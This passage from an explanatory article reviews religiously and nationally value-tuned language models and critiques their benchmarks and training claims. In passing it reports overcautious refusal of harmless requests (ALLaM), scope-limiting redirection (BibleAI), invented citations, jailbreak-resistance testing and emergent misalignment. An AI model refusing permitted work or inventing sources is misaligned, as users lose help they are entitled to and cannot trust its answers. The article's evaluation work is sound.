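The Portuguese increase was much larger, but it came from a minority of answers. Among answers with any religious content, the average score rose from about 1.2 to about 3.0 (calculated by dividing the overall average by the share of such answers). So when the tuned model mentioned religion in Portuguese, it usually gave religion a large role, but nearly four in five answers still had no religious content. OpenScriptura had aimed for religious content in more than 60% of answers.

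On the conversion benchmark, the share of answers that leaned one way or the other rose from 20% to about 64%. The average English score moved by only 0.195, a small but statistically significant change, probably because encouragement for some religions and discouragement for others partly cancelled out. The 64% does not necessarily show that the model treated religions differently, because a model that urged caution about every conversion would also count as biased on this measure.

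Training in Portuguese changed the model's English answers about religion but had little effect on how often it raised religion unprompted in English. Testing only one of these behaviours could therefore give a misleading picture of how far the tuning carried over to English.

Testing without the system prompt was a sensible way to isolate the effect of the training, but OpenScriptura tells people not to use the model that way. With the confessional standards in the prompt, the model might mention religion far more often, but so might the original Qwen3-8B. The project doesn't give scores for either model with the prompt, so a church can't tell from the published scores how much better the tuned model is than the original with the same instructions.

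### Did the model learn Reformed doctrine?

OpenScriptura also reports conversion scores by religion. These are the average English scores for joining four of them:

| Religion joined | Qwen3-8B | Tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Latter-day Saint | 3.93 | 2.39 |
| Catholic | 3.88 | 2.95 |
| Bahá'í | 3.67 | 2.88 |
| Sikh | 3.62 | 3.10 |

The project interprets scores below 4 as encouragement to convert. If that is right, tuning made the model more favorable to all four religions, most of all to the Latter-day Saints. This would be strange for a Reformed model, because Reformed confessions reject Catholic teaching on how people are saved, Latter-day Saints do not accept the doctrine of the Trinity in the historic creeds, and the Bahá'í Faith is a separate religion from Christianity.

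One explanation is that the model learned to approve of religion in general. Sermons and catechisms praise faith and prayer, and a model trained on them might respond warmly to anyone who seems to be seeking God. This fits one result: OpenScriptura says that the tuned model discourages people from becoming atheists or agnostics. OpenScriptura says that the model also discourages people from joining the Jehovah's Witnesses. That fits Reformed doctrine better than a general approval of religion, but nearly all the ordinary models that Israelsen and colleagues tested also discouraged that conversion.

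Tuning may also have strengthened preferences that the model already had. The ordinary models favoured Catholicism, the Bahá'í Faith and Sikhism on average, and disfavoured atheism, agnosticism and the Jehovah's Witnesses. The tuned model's preferences, as OpenScriptura describes them, follow the same pattern. Qwen3-8B gave neutral answers 80% of the time, and training that made it less neutral could have revealed preferences it had learned from its original training data. This doesn't explain why the largest change was for the Latter-day Saints, whose religion was not among those the ordinary models favoured most.

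A more basic problem is that OpenScriptura may have read the scale backwards. In the scoring instructions published by Israelsen and colleagues, 1 means that an answer strongly discourages the conversion and 7 that it strongly encourages it. OpenScriptura says it used the official instructions word for word. If those were the published ones, the tuned model became less favourable towards the Latter-day Saints, Catholicism and the Bahá'í Faith, which is the change a Reformed pastor might want.

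But if the scale is reversed, and OpenScriptura based its statement about atheists, agnostics and Jehovah's Witnesses on the same scores, those scores would mean that the model encourages people to join these groups. A Reformed model should not do that either. The model doesn't consistently follow Reformed doctrine under either reading, and the scores alone don't show which is correct. Since the weights are public, anyone could check by asking the model about a few of these conversions.

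Even a clear result would be weak evidence that the model follows Reformed doctrine, because many Christians who are not Reformed would also discourage someone from becoming an atheist. A better test would use questions on which Christians disagree, such as whether a saved person can lose their salvation, which Reformed churches deny and many Methodists accept. OpenScriptura says its model is solidly Reformed on this and other core doctrines, but its results summary includes no score for doctrinal accuracy.

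The project reports no tests of general abilities or safety. OpenScriptura started from Qwen3-8B, which had already been trained for chat, so comparing how often the two models refuse harmful requests would have been informative and probably easy to run.

### BibleAI and ChristianGPT

BibleAI went through more stages of training than the Reformed model, but its maker, the Bible study app company Rhema, published much less about the results. *Meet BibleAI* presents the model as a proof of concept. It is a version of Google's Gemma 4 E4B with about 8 billion parameters, and anyone can download it. Rhema's app still uses closed models from other companies because Rhema thinks they currently give users a better experience.

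Rhema first continued the model's pretraining on Christian texts. According to the copy of the model card posted by Avertry, it then used supervised fine-tuning on 15,289 examples. It finished with DPO on 967 pairs of answers that people had ranked. Both later stages used LoRA. In the supervised stage, Rhema trained about 170 million parameters, or 2.08% of the total.

Rhema says the small preference stage shaped how the model behaves in conversation more than any other stage did. That would fit Bhatia and colleagues' results if the two answers in each pair expressed different values. But Rhema may be describing changes in manner, such as admitting uncertainty, more than changes in belief.

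The model card gives training losses but no benchmark results. At the end of supervised fine-tuning, the loss was 0.185 on the training examples and 0.437 on 1,601 examples that Rhema had held back. This means the model typically gave the correct next piece of text a probability of about 83% on the training examples and 65% on the others, so it had partly memorised the training examples. The DPO loss fell from about 0.69 to 0.061, which shows that the model had learned to favour the better answers in the 967 training pairs, but not whether it gives better answers to new questions.

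Rhema put most of its effort into stopping BibleAI from inventing Bible verses and quotations. It says it trained the model to quote Scripture only from an explicit reference, to leave out Greek or Hebrew when unsure, and to redirect unrelated requests, such as for help with a résumé. The recommended system prompt contains similar instructions, so some of this behaviour may come from the prompt. Redirecting unrelated requests limits the model's subject matter and has little to do with safety. Rhema hasn't published a test of how BibleAI responds to dangerous requests or how often it still invents verses.

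Rhema admits that BibleAI sometimes gives Reformed interpretations when it should present several traditions. Nobody set out to make it Reformed. The lean may be a side effect of the Christian texts Rhema chose, like the political shifts that Bhatia and colleagues saw. It could also come from Gemma or from the people who ranked the answers. Rhema said it would publish its data recipe, which would help identify the cause.

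Christian developers were fine-tuning open-weight models well before this. In 2023 AI for the Church made ChristianGPT from Llama-2-chat-7B, which Meta had already trained for conversation. AI for the Church trained it on 30,000 question-and-answer pairs based on data from users of a Bible chat service, after removing personal information. GPT-3.5 had written the answers, using a prompt that told it how to respond. AI for the Church recognised that such answers could be unreliable on important points of doctrine, and says it filtered out the unreliable ones.

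This was a cheap way to get many examples, but ChristianGPT learned to imitate a secular company's model, GPT-3.5, writing as a Christian. It probably picked up some of GPT-3.5's cautious, evasive style along with the theology. PoliTune's machine-written answers had a similar weakness.

AI for the Church then trained ChristianGPT further on denominational data to make versions such as ChristianGPT-catholic. Each version was therefore trained on the same 30,000 general answers before any data specific to its church. A Catholic version might still give a broadly Protestant answer on a subject that the Catholic data didn't cover. This shared training also makes the versions less useful for comparing religions than Six Llamas, a project that trained one base model separately on several traditions.

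AI for the Church also released software that lets other organisations train a model on their own file of doctrinal examples with a few lines of code. Its description of the models includes no evaluation of doctrine or ability and no safety test. Meta had released the Llama model with extensive safety training, so comparing it with ChristianGPT could have shown early on whether religious tuning weakens refusals, but nobody published that comparison.

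### Gloo's models and its benchmark

Pat Gelsinger, a former Intel chief executive, leads Gloo, the church technology company that keeps its tuned models closed. According to The Star's *China’s Qwen and DeepSeek edge out US AI models*, Gelsinger said in January 2025 that Gloo had switched from OpenAI's models to DeepSeek's, and it has since built Christian models on DeepSeek.

The main evidence for Gloo's models comes from Gloo's own benchmark, Flourishing AI Christian (FAI-C), which Skytland, Parsons and colleagues (2026) describe in *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence Through a Christian Understanding of Human Flourishing*. A model answers 807 questions about seven areas of life, such as health, money, relationships and faith. About 43% are factual, and the rest ask for advice or judgement. Language models playing Christian experts mark the open answers. A general version, FAI-G, uses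 the same questions with secular experts, so the difference between a model's two scores shows the effect of changing the judges.

The overall score is the geometric mean of the scores s₁ to s₇ for the seven areas:

score = (s₁ × s₂ × … × s₇)^(1/7)

A low score in one area lowers the overall score more than it would lower an ordinary average. Gloo chose this formula because it believes people flourish only when all seven areas go well at once.

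In December 2025, twenty leading models averaged 78 out of 100 on the general version and 61 on the Christian one. Their average faith score was 79 on the general version and 48 on the Christian one, while their average health score differed less, at 80 and 75. Alibaba's Qwen3 235B had the highest Christian score, at 70.

Skytland and colleagues interpret the drop as a secular bias that the models present as neutrality. In one of their examples, a user who has been hurt by a friend asks for help with forgiveness, without mentioning religion. An answer that suggests writing in a journal and talking to a therapist gets a low Christian score, while one that cites Ephesians and suggests prayer gets a high score. FAI-C therefore mostly measures whether a model offers Christian advice to someone who hasn't asked for it. A Muslim or an atheist with the same question might reasonably prefer the first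 answer.

The researchers acknowledge that models can write from a Christian perspective when users ask. They left it to later work to test whether a system prompt asking for that perspective would raise the scores. If one sentence in a prompt closed most of the gap, a church would have little reason to pay for a tuned model, unless the tuned model kept writing from that perspective in situations where the prompted one stopped.

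Gloo's *Flourishing AI Initiative* (2025) claims a large benefit for tuning. Gloo's models scored between 72 and 85 on faith, averaging 78, compared with 49 for the leading models. The report describes this as an advantage of more than 30 points on FAI-C, but the gap on faith alone is 29 points, and Gloo's guide for developers explicitly states that the gain is in faith.

It is unclear how much of that gain came from fine-tuning. Gloo compared its version of DeepSeek R1 with DeepSeek V3.2, a different model. In Skytland and colleagues' results, the original R1 scored 66 overall and V3.2 scored 61, so R1 was ahead before Gloo changed it. The December report says Gloo had trained its models on a Christian worldview, but Gloo's *Flourishing AI Initiative Insights Report* (2026) describes one of them as DeepSeek R1 "with Gloo guardrails", a term that usually means instructions or filters around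 a model. Gloo didn't test any model with these guardrails in June 2026, so the newer results don't resolve the question.

Gloo also has a conflict of interest. It helped write the questions and the marking scheme, ran the tests, and sells a model that does well on them. This could distort the results even without cheating. A developer that knows answers score higher for referring to Scripture and stewardship of money can train a model to include those references, which will raise its score even if its advice doesn't improve.

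Outside experts reviewed the questions, but Gloo has not released the full set or the models' answers, so other people can't easily check the marking. Skytland and colleagues compared two judge models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, and found that they ranked models similarly. But both come from OpenAI and could make the same mistakes. The researchers plan to have pastors and theologians check the judges' marks.

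The June results also suggest that the scores are not very stable. GPT-OSS 120B improved between the two rounds, and some of its answers on faith went from 0 to scores in the 70s and 80s. Gloo describes the newer answers as warmer and more spiritual. But GPT-OSS is an open-weight model whose published weights do not change, so the improvement must have come from something else, such as random variation in the answers, a change in how a hosting company ran the model, or a change in the judges. Over the same period, GPT-5.1's accuracy on the general version's factual questions about character fell from 83% to 37%, and Gloo doesn't explain why. Because scores shifted this much for models that Gloo did not build, small differences between models mean little.

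Other religious developers have the same conflict of interest. The maker of TrueCatholic AI also runs the Catholic Faithfulness Index (2026), which ranks that model against others. The developer discloses this and says it publishes every answer and its scoring method, so readers can at least check the scores for bias. OpenScriptura avoided more of the conflict by using CEFE-AI's questions and instructions, although it still chose the judge and ran the tests itself.

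Gloo says more about safety than the other builders do. Gloo's *Our AI Models* mentions filters that each organisation can set and "explicit rejection training" on unsafe or misleading answers. It also says that Gloo uses no unfiltered web data in training, which can only apply to the training Gloo added, because DeepSeek had already trained the underlying models on large amounts of web text. Gloo gives no refusal rates or other safety results, and FAI-C doesn't provide them either, because its designers deliberately avoided polarising and adversarial questions.

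A safety test for a Christian model would need to cover pastoral situations as well as requests for dangerous instructions. FideAI, a project that evaluates AI systems' moral and religious guidance, includes a category for whether a system recognises its limits and refers people to human help. If a user asks how to forgive a violent husband, a model could answer with accurate theology and several verses and still put the user in danger by failing to ask whether they are safe at home.

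## One base model trained on several religions

OpenScriptura, Rhema and Gloo started from different base models and used different data, so nobody can tell whether a difference between their models comes from theology. Training copies of one base model on different faiths removes the difference in base model. Neuman and colleagues (2026) did this in *Six Llamas* with a large collection of religious texts, and AtakanTekparmak did it in *Weird-SFT Religious Behavioral-Attribute LoRA Adapters* with short accounts of how believers eat, dress and pray.

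### Six Llamas

Neuman and colleagues compared an unmodified Llama 3.1 8B with five versions they had trained with LoRA, one each on Christian, Muslim, Jewish, Hindu and Buddhist texts. According to *Recent Work*, the group's project page, the texts totaled 100 million tokens, the pieces of words a model reads and writes. An English Bible has roughly 800,000 words, so the collection must have included much more than one copy of each religion's main scripture.

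The researchers put 17 ethical prompts to all six models at ten temperature settings. A higher temperature makes a model more likely to choose less probable words. The models' answers agreed on the trolley problem, which asks whether to divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five, but differed on other prompts. The unmodified base model was the most consistent, at 88.3%.

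The prompts seem to be a set that the group also uses in other work. Dasdan, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Frame-Conditioned Moral Computation in Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct*, list six dilemmas, seven policy questions on subjects such as abortion and gun control, and four questions about ethics itself. Some of these give a religious model more room to differ than others. *Recent Work* reports that ordinary models put care and fairness first and give less weight to authority, loyalty and sanctity, which matter a great deal in religious law and ritual. One prompt is to rank these five concerns, so religious training could plausibly change the answer. But no scripture covers American gun control, so a tuned model has to extend what it learned from the texts or fall back on what the base model would have written.

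The tuned models' agreement on the trolley problem is weak evidence that the religions agree. All five models were fine-tuned from the same Llama model, whose training data probably included many web discussions of this dilemma, and fine-tuning may not have changed the base model's usual answer.

A better test would use two versions of the dilemma, one in which the five people share the model's faith and the single person does not, and one with the groups reversed. Both are among the 31 versions that Dasdan and colleagues gave the chat-trained Llama 3.1 8B, which recommended intervening in 19, advised against it in one and reached no definite verdict in 11. If a Muslim or Hindu Llama favoured people of its own faith in these two versions and the untouched model didn't, the training would have changed something more important than vocabulary.

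The base model's higher consistency does not show that religious tuning damages moral judgement, because a model can be consistent and wrong. In *Consistency Is Not Validity*, De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) trained a small Gemma model to write better moral arguments. Afterwards it changed its verdict less often when they reversed the order of the options (in 6.6% of ambiguous cases, down from 14.3%), but its accuracy at identifying the morals of fables fell from 56.5% to 53.4%. The tuned Llamas may also have been less consistent because they sometimes gave the base model's answer and sometimes one closer to the texts they were tuned on.

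Inconsistency also makes small differences between the Llamas hard to interpret. If 88.3% means that the base model departed from its usual position in 11.7% of answers, that is equivalent to about two of the 17 prompts. A religious Llama that differed from it on two prompts would be within the base model's own variation. Running the prompts at ten temperatures doesn't solve this, because it only produces more answers to the same 17 prompts.

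Rephrasing a question could remove an apparent difference between Buddhist and Hindu ethics, because wording can change a model's moral judgements. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) found that retelling a scenario from another perspective reversed models' verdicts in 21% to 27% of cases. *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026) reports that adding morally irrelevant material shifted judgements by 30% or more in some cases.

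### Habits without doctrine

AtakanTekparmak trained Qwen3.5-4B on about 90 first-person statements per faith, covering diet, dress, prayer times, money and conduct. The statements never name the religion and express no values. Betley, Cocola and Evans had previously found that models can infer a whole identity from narrow facts. AtakanTekparmak wanted to know whether teaching a model what a devout person does would also change what it values.

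Six groups of models each learned the habits of one religion: Buddhism, Christianity, Judaism, Islam, Hinduism or Sikhism. A seventh learned a combination. One control group learned secular habits, and another learned shuffled statements. AtakanTekparmak trained three models per group with different random seeds, which affect details such as the order of the examples. This produced 27 small LoRA files, known as adapters.

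The models with Jewish habits scored 0.050 higher than the untouched Qwen on the commonsense section of ETHICS, a benchmark that tests whether a model recognises wrong actions. Those with Muslim habits scored 0.042 higher. AtakanTekparmak calls this a real and consistent signal, but says it isn't robustly significant with only three runs.

Chance could easily produce such a pattern. Suppose the training had no effect and each run was equally likely to score above or below the untouched model. All three runs in a given group would then score higher one time in eight. The probability of this happening in at least two of the seven religious groups would be

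1 − (7/8)⁷ − 7 × (1/8) × (7/8)⁶ ≈ 0.21

AtakanTekparmak used other tests of values too and reports these gains on only one of them, which makes a lucky result more likely still.

A larger experiment suggests how much training runs can vary. For *RLCF ICMI-018 LoRA Adapters*, Christian Machine Intelligence trained Qwen3.5-27B by reinforcement learning, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 scoring its moral reasoning against a one-line Christian criterion. Five runs with a criterion about the imitation of Christ changed accuracy on 450 moral choices by between −2.00 and +7.75 percentage points. Depending on which three of those runs were averaged, the mean gain could be as low as 1.4 points or as high as 5.7. A criterion about the moral depth of Christian tradition gave much steadier gains, between 4.03 and 4.94 points. Three runs may therefore be enough for some kinds of training and far too few for others.

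The labels in the ETHICS benchmark reflect common moral opinion, so even a solid gain would show closer agreement with that opinion, not that a model had acquired Jewish or Muslim values. A model that had absorbed Orthodox Jewish law might lose points for objecting to someone driving on a Saturday.

The two control groups could have shown whether religion caused the gains. The secular group would show how much of a change comes from training on first-person statements about habits of any kind. The shuffled group keeps the material but breaks up patterns in it. However, AtakanTekparmak compares the Jewish and Muslim gains with the untouched model and gives no scores for the controls. If the secular models also gained 0.04, religion would probably have little to do with the result. The adapters are public, so anyone can measure the controls.

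The models for six of the seven religious groups stopped presenting themselves as an AI. When asked open questions about their worldview, they answered as a specific human believer, even though the questions named no religion. A church might not want this, because a user could think they were confiding in a person.

Part of the change may be unrelated to faith. Someone who writes about what they eat and wear is obviously human, and a model could learn to write as a human from a secular diary. *Replicating the Emergent Misalignment model suggests it is unfiltered, not unaligned* describes a version of GPT-4o trained on insecure code. When asked to act drunk and say what excited it most, it gave answers that a judge model considered far more likely to come from a human than the original model's answers. So different kinds of fine-tuning may weaken a model's tendency to answer as an AI. That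 wouldn't explain why the Qwen models sounded devout, so their devout tone is better evidence that they had connected habits of eating and dress with a religion.

### Gains that any text might produce

An earlier experiment shows why controls are needed. In *Measuring Spiritual Values and Biases of Large Language Models*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2024) continued training GPT-2 Medium, a small and by then old model, on one religion's scriptures at a time, then tested how well each version detected hate speech. The table gives F1 scores from 0 to 100, which combine how much of the hate speech a model catches with how often the text it flags is hate speech.

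| Training text | Hate against Buddhists | Christians | Hindus | Muslims | Jews | All groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.43 | 36.87 | 36.30 | 53.28 | 54.54 | 53.30 |
| Bible | 38.86 | 43.70 | 40.96 | 61.83 | 64.35 | 62.36 |
| Quran | 36.09 | 38.27 | 37.54 | 56.30 | 58.29 | 56.85 |
| Pali canon (Buddhist) | 36.42 | 38.00 | 37.74 | 54.19 | 55.13 | 54.44 |
| Vedas (Hindu) | 41.68 | 45.41 | 43.09 | 66.60 | 69.50 | 67.14 |
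| Tanakh (Jewish) | 36.34 | 46.17 | 36.91 | 59.95 | 60.23 | 59.86 |

Training on any of the scriptures improved the model's detection of hatred towards every group. Liu and colleagues take this as evidence that spiritual content helps models with humanistic tasks. Only the Hindu version was the best at recognising hatred of its own religion's followers, and it also scored highest for Buddhists, Muslims and Jews. If scripture had taught a model sympathy for its own religion, each version should have been the best at recognising hatred of that religion's followers.

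There are more ordinary explanations. GPT-2 had no chat training, so Liu and colleagues showed it four worked examples and used another model to sort its replies into hate speech, no hate speech or unclear. Training on any long, well-formed text might have made the replies easier to sort. The tuned versions may also have become more likely to label posts hateful, which can raise an F1 score without the model getting better at recognising hate speech. Liu and colleagues didn't train a version on unrelated text, such as cookery books or Victorian novels, which would have helped to rule out these explanations.

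*Small edits, large models* (2026) trained one model on text about animal welfare and another on control text, then measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts a text better. On animal welfare text, the original model scored 11.9, the animal welfare model 8.4 and the control model 12.4. On control text, the pattern reversed, with the control model at 11.4 and the animal welfare model at 16.1. The improvements therefore came from the subject matter and not from extra training in general. However, a model can become better at predicting an argument without becoming more likely to endorse it.

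### Values or a way of writing

A model trained on scripture could learn its distinctive style and sound religious without making different moral choices. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues found a similar effect in a Gemma model they trained to argue about dilemmas from classic novels under five ethical frameworks, including Kantian ethics and utilitarianism. The model learned from the arguments it judged best. Its use of words such as "must" and "should" rose by about one standard deviation, and 86% of the stylistic features that changed reliably moved in the same direction under every framework. Kantian vocabulary even became rarer in answers to Kantian prompts. The researchers conclude that the model had learned a style suited to giving verdicts, not an ethical doctrine.

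Their training rewarded good arguments, whereas the religious Llamas learned by predicting religious texts and would pick up more doctrinal language. The same check would still be useful for *Six Llamas*. If all five tuned models became more commanding and hedged less, much of their difference from the untuned model would come from a style that religious texts share.

Readers can also mistake a model's style for knowledge, because a model can learn how scholars cite sources without reliably learning what those sources say. The Catholic adapter *scholastic llm sft v2* was trained on the Catechism of the Catholic Church and works by Aquinas and Augustine. Its developer warns that it confidently invents citations, including Catechism paragraph numbers that look real.

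Language models used as judges may reward the wrong thing. In one of Christian Machine Intelligence's runs on the imitation of Christ, Claude's rating of the model's reasoning rose by 0.247 on a scale from 0 to 5, while the accuracy of the model's choices fell by 2 points. The fall could be chance (p = 0.118), but the rating didn't track accuracy in that run. *Existential Indifference* (2026) gives another example, in which a control version of Llama 3.1 8B wrote in a purposeful, ambitious tone. Because of that tone, an automatic scorer placed some of the output closer to indifference about the model's own survival, even though the content expressed the opposite.

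Religious texts differ in both subject and style, which makes the two hard to separate after training. *Style or Content?* (2026) examined this problem in programs that classify writing styles. The programs gradually discarded information about content when different styles covered the same content, but kept it and used it as a shortcut when each style had its own content. In the second case, high accuracy did not prove that they had learned style.

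Researchers could adapt this idea to religion by training separate models on Catholic, Sunni and Theravada Buddhist answers to the same questions, all written in the same plain modern English, and another model on secular advice in biblical language. Differences among the three religious models would have to come from content, while the secular model would show the effect of style alone. AtakanTekparmak's statements partly do this, since they describe everyday habits without stating doctrine, but they are written in a human first-person voice that may have its own effects.

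How a value is written also matters. Zhang (2026), in *Beyond Creed*, used small LoRA training sets to teach several models, including Llama 3.1 8B, safety rules written in different forms. On Llama and Gemma, a creed-like version worked better than plain rules, but a version without statements of identity worked better than both. So a Christian Llama and a Hindu one might behave differently, even where the moral teaching was similar, because one was trained on more commandments and the other on more narrative poetry.

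### Texts and living traditions

Labeling a model Christian or Hindu because of its training texts ignores how believers interpret and use those texts. Hutchinson (2024) points out in *Modeling the Sacred* that religions vary by region and absorb local practices, so treating them as discrete entities can be misleading. People often translate scripture to attract new followers, and a model trained on an English translation learns the translator's vocabulary and emphasis along with the religion's teaching. Some religions also share scripture. A Christian model and a Jewish model, for example, may agree partly because both were trained on the books that Christians call the Old Testament.

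AtakanTekparmak is more specific about which branch of each religion its adapters represent. The Christian habits are Roman Catholic, the Jewish ones Orthodox, the Muslim ones Sunni and the Sikh ones those of the Khalsa, the community of initiated Sikhs. The Buddhist habits lean towards lay Theravada practice and the Hindu ones towards Vaishnava practice. This makes the models easier to interpret, but the results apply less widely. A result for Orthodox dietary rules and prayer times, for example, may not apply to a Reform Jew who follows neither.

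The *Multi-model Interreligious Roleplay Archive* was designed to include variety within each religion. In it, GPT-4o, GPT-5, Claude 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 play six Christian and six Muslim personas that draw on the expertise of religious scholars. The models only played roles, so the archive contains no evidence about training. But the same approach would improve an experiment like *Six Llamas*. Researchers could train several Christian and several Muslim versions of one base model, then test whether Christian and Muslim models differ more from each other than a Catholic model differs from a Pentecostal one.

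## Models for Muslim users and for national values: NurAI, Fanar, ALLaM and Apertus

Muslims follow several schools of law, which can give different answers to the same question about food, money or marriage. A company that builds one model for Muslims therefore has to decide whose answers the model should give. Governments and universities that build national models face a similar choice, because citizens disagree about values too.

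### NurAI

Zetrix AI, a Malaysian technology company, released a chatbot called NurAI in August 2025 and described it as the first language model aligned with Shariah, or Islamic law. Zetrix began with the Shafi'i madhhab, or school of law, which most Muslims in Malaysia, Indonesia and Brunei follow. In The Sun Malaysia's *Zetrix AI to promote use of NurAI to global Muslim population*, the company's head of AI development, Fadzli Shah, calls this approach "One Madhhab at a Time". He expects fine-tuning for the first school to help the company with the second, third and fourth. Sunni Islam has four main schools, so the plan seems to leave out Shia law.

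Press accounts disagree about whether Zetrix built NurAI on an existing model. Malay Mail (2025), citing Bloomberg, describes NurAI as based on DeepSeek V3, a Chinese open-weight model, and Islamonweb's *Malaysia Launches First Shariah-Aligned AI Language Model* gives a similar account. But Free Malaysia Today's *Zetrix unveils AI chatbot for Muslims with DeepSeek’s knowhow* reports that Zetrix built its own architecture using approaches V3 had popularised, with help from about ten DeepSeek researchers. NurAI is a value-tuned model in the strict sense if Zetrix fine-tuned V3. If Zetrix borrowed only the design, it had to train a model from scratch, which costs far more. Fadzli's remarks about fine-tuning are consistent with both accounts, since a company can also fine-tune its own model.

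Zetrix offers NurAI only through apps and a website. It does not appear to have published any evaluation of the model, or the weights that would let others check it. Zetrix's *Malaysia Builds the World’s First Shariah-Aligned AI* mentions a supervisory board of Shariah experts and work with religious bodies such as Egypt's Al-Azhar. The work with religious bodies concerns future frameworks for Islamic AI, so it isn't an endorsement of NurAI's answers. The lack of published tests matters more because Zetrix is already working to automate administration in Malaysia's Shariah courts, and has signed a letter of intent with the government on Shariah certification of AI, as PR Newswire's *Malaysia and Zetrix AI Partner to Build Global Standards* (2025) reports.

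### Fanar

Qatar and Saudi Arabia have both released national models that anyone can download. The Qatar Computing Research Institute built Qatar's model, Fanar. *Fanar* (2025) describes two early models, one trained from scratch and one that started from Google's Gemma 2. *Fanar 2.0* (Abbas, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger successor, Fanar-27B, which started from Gemma 3 27B. The institute used the version that Google had only pretrained, so Fanar's refusals come from the institute's own training.

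Most of the work went into language. The team continued pretraining on about 120 billion tokens of selected text, then fine-tuned the model on nearly four million examples covering areas such as grammar, reasoning and conversation. For cultural values, Abbas and colleagues built separate data. They began with answers that users of Fanar's public service had flagged, and sorted them into themes such as family, public conduct, religious tradition and regional politics. For each theme, they used language models to write some answers that fitted local values and others that violated them, deliberately choosing models without safety training for the violating answers. They then used DPO to make Fanar more likely to give the answers that fitted. Bhatia and colleagues' results support using pairs like these, in which the two answers disagree about the value being taught.

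Several language models judged the data, and the team kept a pair of answers only if the better one scored at least one point higher. But the team's tests suggest that such judges are unreliable on culture. Human annotators' ratings of cultural fit on 1,448 questions and answers agreed at 0.64, where 1 is perfect agreement. Qwen2.5-72B and Qwen3-32B, which helped select the training data, scored 0.52 and 0.47.

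Abbas and colleagues also compared Fanar with other models. The table includes Jais 2, an Emirati model trained from scratch, and Google's own chat version of Gemma 3. Higher scores are better in every column.

| Model | Knowledge of Islam | Arabic cultural alignment | Safety and alignment | Resistance to jailbreaks | Avoiding needless refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fanar-27B | 85.38 | 4.32 | 86.51 | 59.72 | 94.66 |
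| ALLaM 7B | 84.56 | 4.10 | 98.14 | 81.57 | 84.05 |
| Jais 2 70B | 89.03 | 3.30 | 93.57 | 58.88 | 87.58 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 83.35 | 3.34 | 92.75 | 47.99 | 94.64 |

Jais scores highest on knowledge of Islam but lowest on cultural alignment, so knowing a tradition and answering in line with its values are partly separate. However, the Fanar team created the alignment test and ran it after each training stage to guide its work, which gives Fanar an advantage. ALLaM's high score is more convincing because a different organisation trained that model.

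Fanar slightly outscored Gemma's chat version on MMLU (78.89 to 77.38) but did worse in English conversation and mathematics. It scored 23.3 to Gemma's 40.0 on problems from AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition. The two models differ in nearly all their chat training, so the gap can't be attributed to cultural values.

The safety results are also mixed. Fanar resisted jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals) better than Gemma did. Abbas and colleagues interpret Fanar's score of 86.51 for safety and alignment as a sign of strong safeguards, but it was the lowest score among the nine models they tested.

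Fanar's public service has two protections that people who run only the language model don't get. A separate system retrieves Islamic sources, and a filter called FanarGuard scores each answer separately for harmlessness and cultural fit. A recipe for a rum-soaked Caribbean cake, for example, is harmless but a poor cultural fit.

### What 2,800 examples changed

The institute has also run a better-controlled experiment on Islamic values. In *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data*, Sencar, Beka and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter Gemma model twice with the same general-purpose data. In the second run they added about 2,800 answers written or approved by seven experts in Islamic thought. These answers made up about 0.1% of the 2.94 million examples in the full training set.

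The experts had spent about a year questioning several models on medicine, politics and women's rights as well as theology, and noting where the answers went wrong by the standards of their framework. They wanted Islamic concepts to shape the reasoning of an answer, not just to have a quotation added to a secular one.

Three senior experts then compared the two models' answers to 150 new questions without knowing which model wrote which. They preferred the model with the added answers in 51.3% of judgements and the other in 14.4%. In the rest, the answers tied or both failed. General ability barely changed, with MMLU moving from 56.34 to 56.02. The score for knowledge of Islam also barely changed (74.21 and 74.01), so the training changed how the model used its existing knowledge and added few new facts.

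Adding 5,386 preference pairs made little further difference. The experts preferred the model trained on both the added answers and the preference pairs in 28.0% of judgements, and the one trained only on the added answers in 20.9%, but the difference was not statistically significant.

There are two reasons to be cautious about the main result. The judges were the senior experts who had led the work on the framework. The tuned model's answers also averaged 340 words instead of 152, and longer answers tended to win. Some of the extra length was intended, because the framework calls for context and the range of scholarly views, but the experts may also have liked length for its own sake. Sencar and colleagues' main results include no test of whether the model still refused harmful requests.

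### ALLaM

The Saudi Data and AI Authority created ALLaM. According to *A Red Teaming Framework for Large Language Models* (2026), three of the original models started from Meta's Llama 2 weights, and the developers trained a fourth, with 7 billion parameters, from scratch. They trained the series on 1.2 trillion tokens of Arabic and English, then applied supervised fine-tuning and DPO. The downloadable version in the table above has 7 billion parameters and was also trained from scratch, so its training could not have replaced the values of an outside base model.

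ALLaM's developers present it mainly as a language project. The conclusion of *ALLaM* (2024) attributes the results to translated data, "knowledge encoding" and training on human preferences, and doesn't mention Saudi or Islamic values. It is therefore unclear why the model scored so well on Fanar's cultural test.

Accounts of ALLaM's safety training also differ. *SalamahBench* (2026), a safety benchmark for Arabic models, describes the published methods for both Fanar and ALLaM as focused more on culture and language than on preventing harm. ALLaM's developers say they gave it comprehensive safety training, and the test results support them. ALLaM scored highest of the nine models for safety and for resisting jailbreaks. It may also be overcautious, since it was more likely than Fanar or Gemma to refuse harmless requests.

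A larger version of ALLaM, with 34 billion parameters, powers HUMAIN Chat, a closed Saudi service. Nacar (2025), in *UI-Level Evaluation of ALLaM 34B*, ran 23 prompts through the service five times each, including some designed to provoke unsafe answers, and judged the model robust and culturally grounded. Because the service is closed, filters or a system prompt may account for some of these results.

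### Apertus and the Swiss AI Charter

The developers of Apertus, a Swiss public model, wrote down the values they wanted before training the model to follow them. *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) describes versions with 8 and 70 billion parameters. A group led by the universities EPFL and ETH Zurich and the national supercomputing centre built them from scratch and published the weights, code and training recipes.

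Their Swiss AI Charter has 11 articles based on constitutional values such as neutrality, consensus and federalism. Much of it, such as the articles on accuracy and preventing harm, would suit any chatbot. Article 7 is more distinctively Swiss. Under it, the model should seek consensus, prefer local and decentralised solutions, and encourage "steady, careful steps" over radical change. These are political preferences, even if many Swiss people take them for granted.

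The charter training had four steps:

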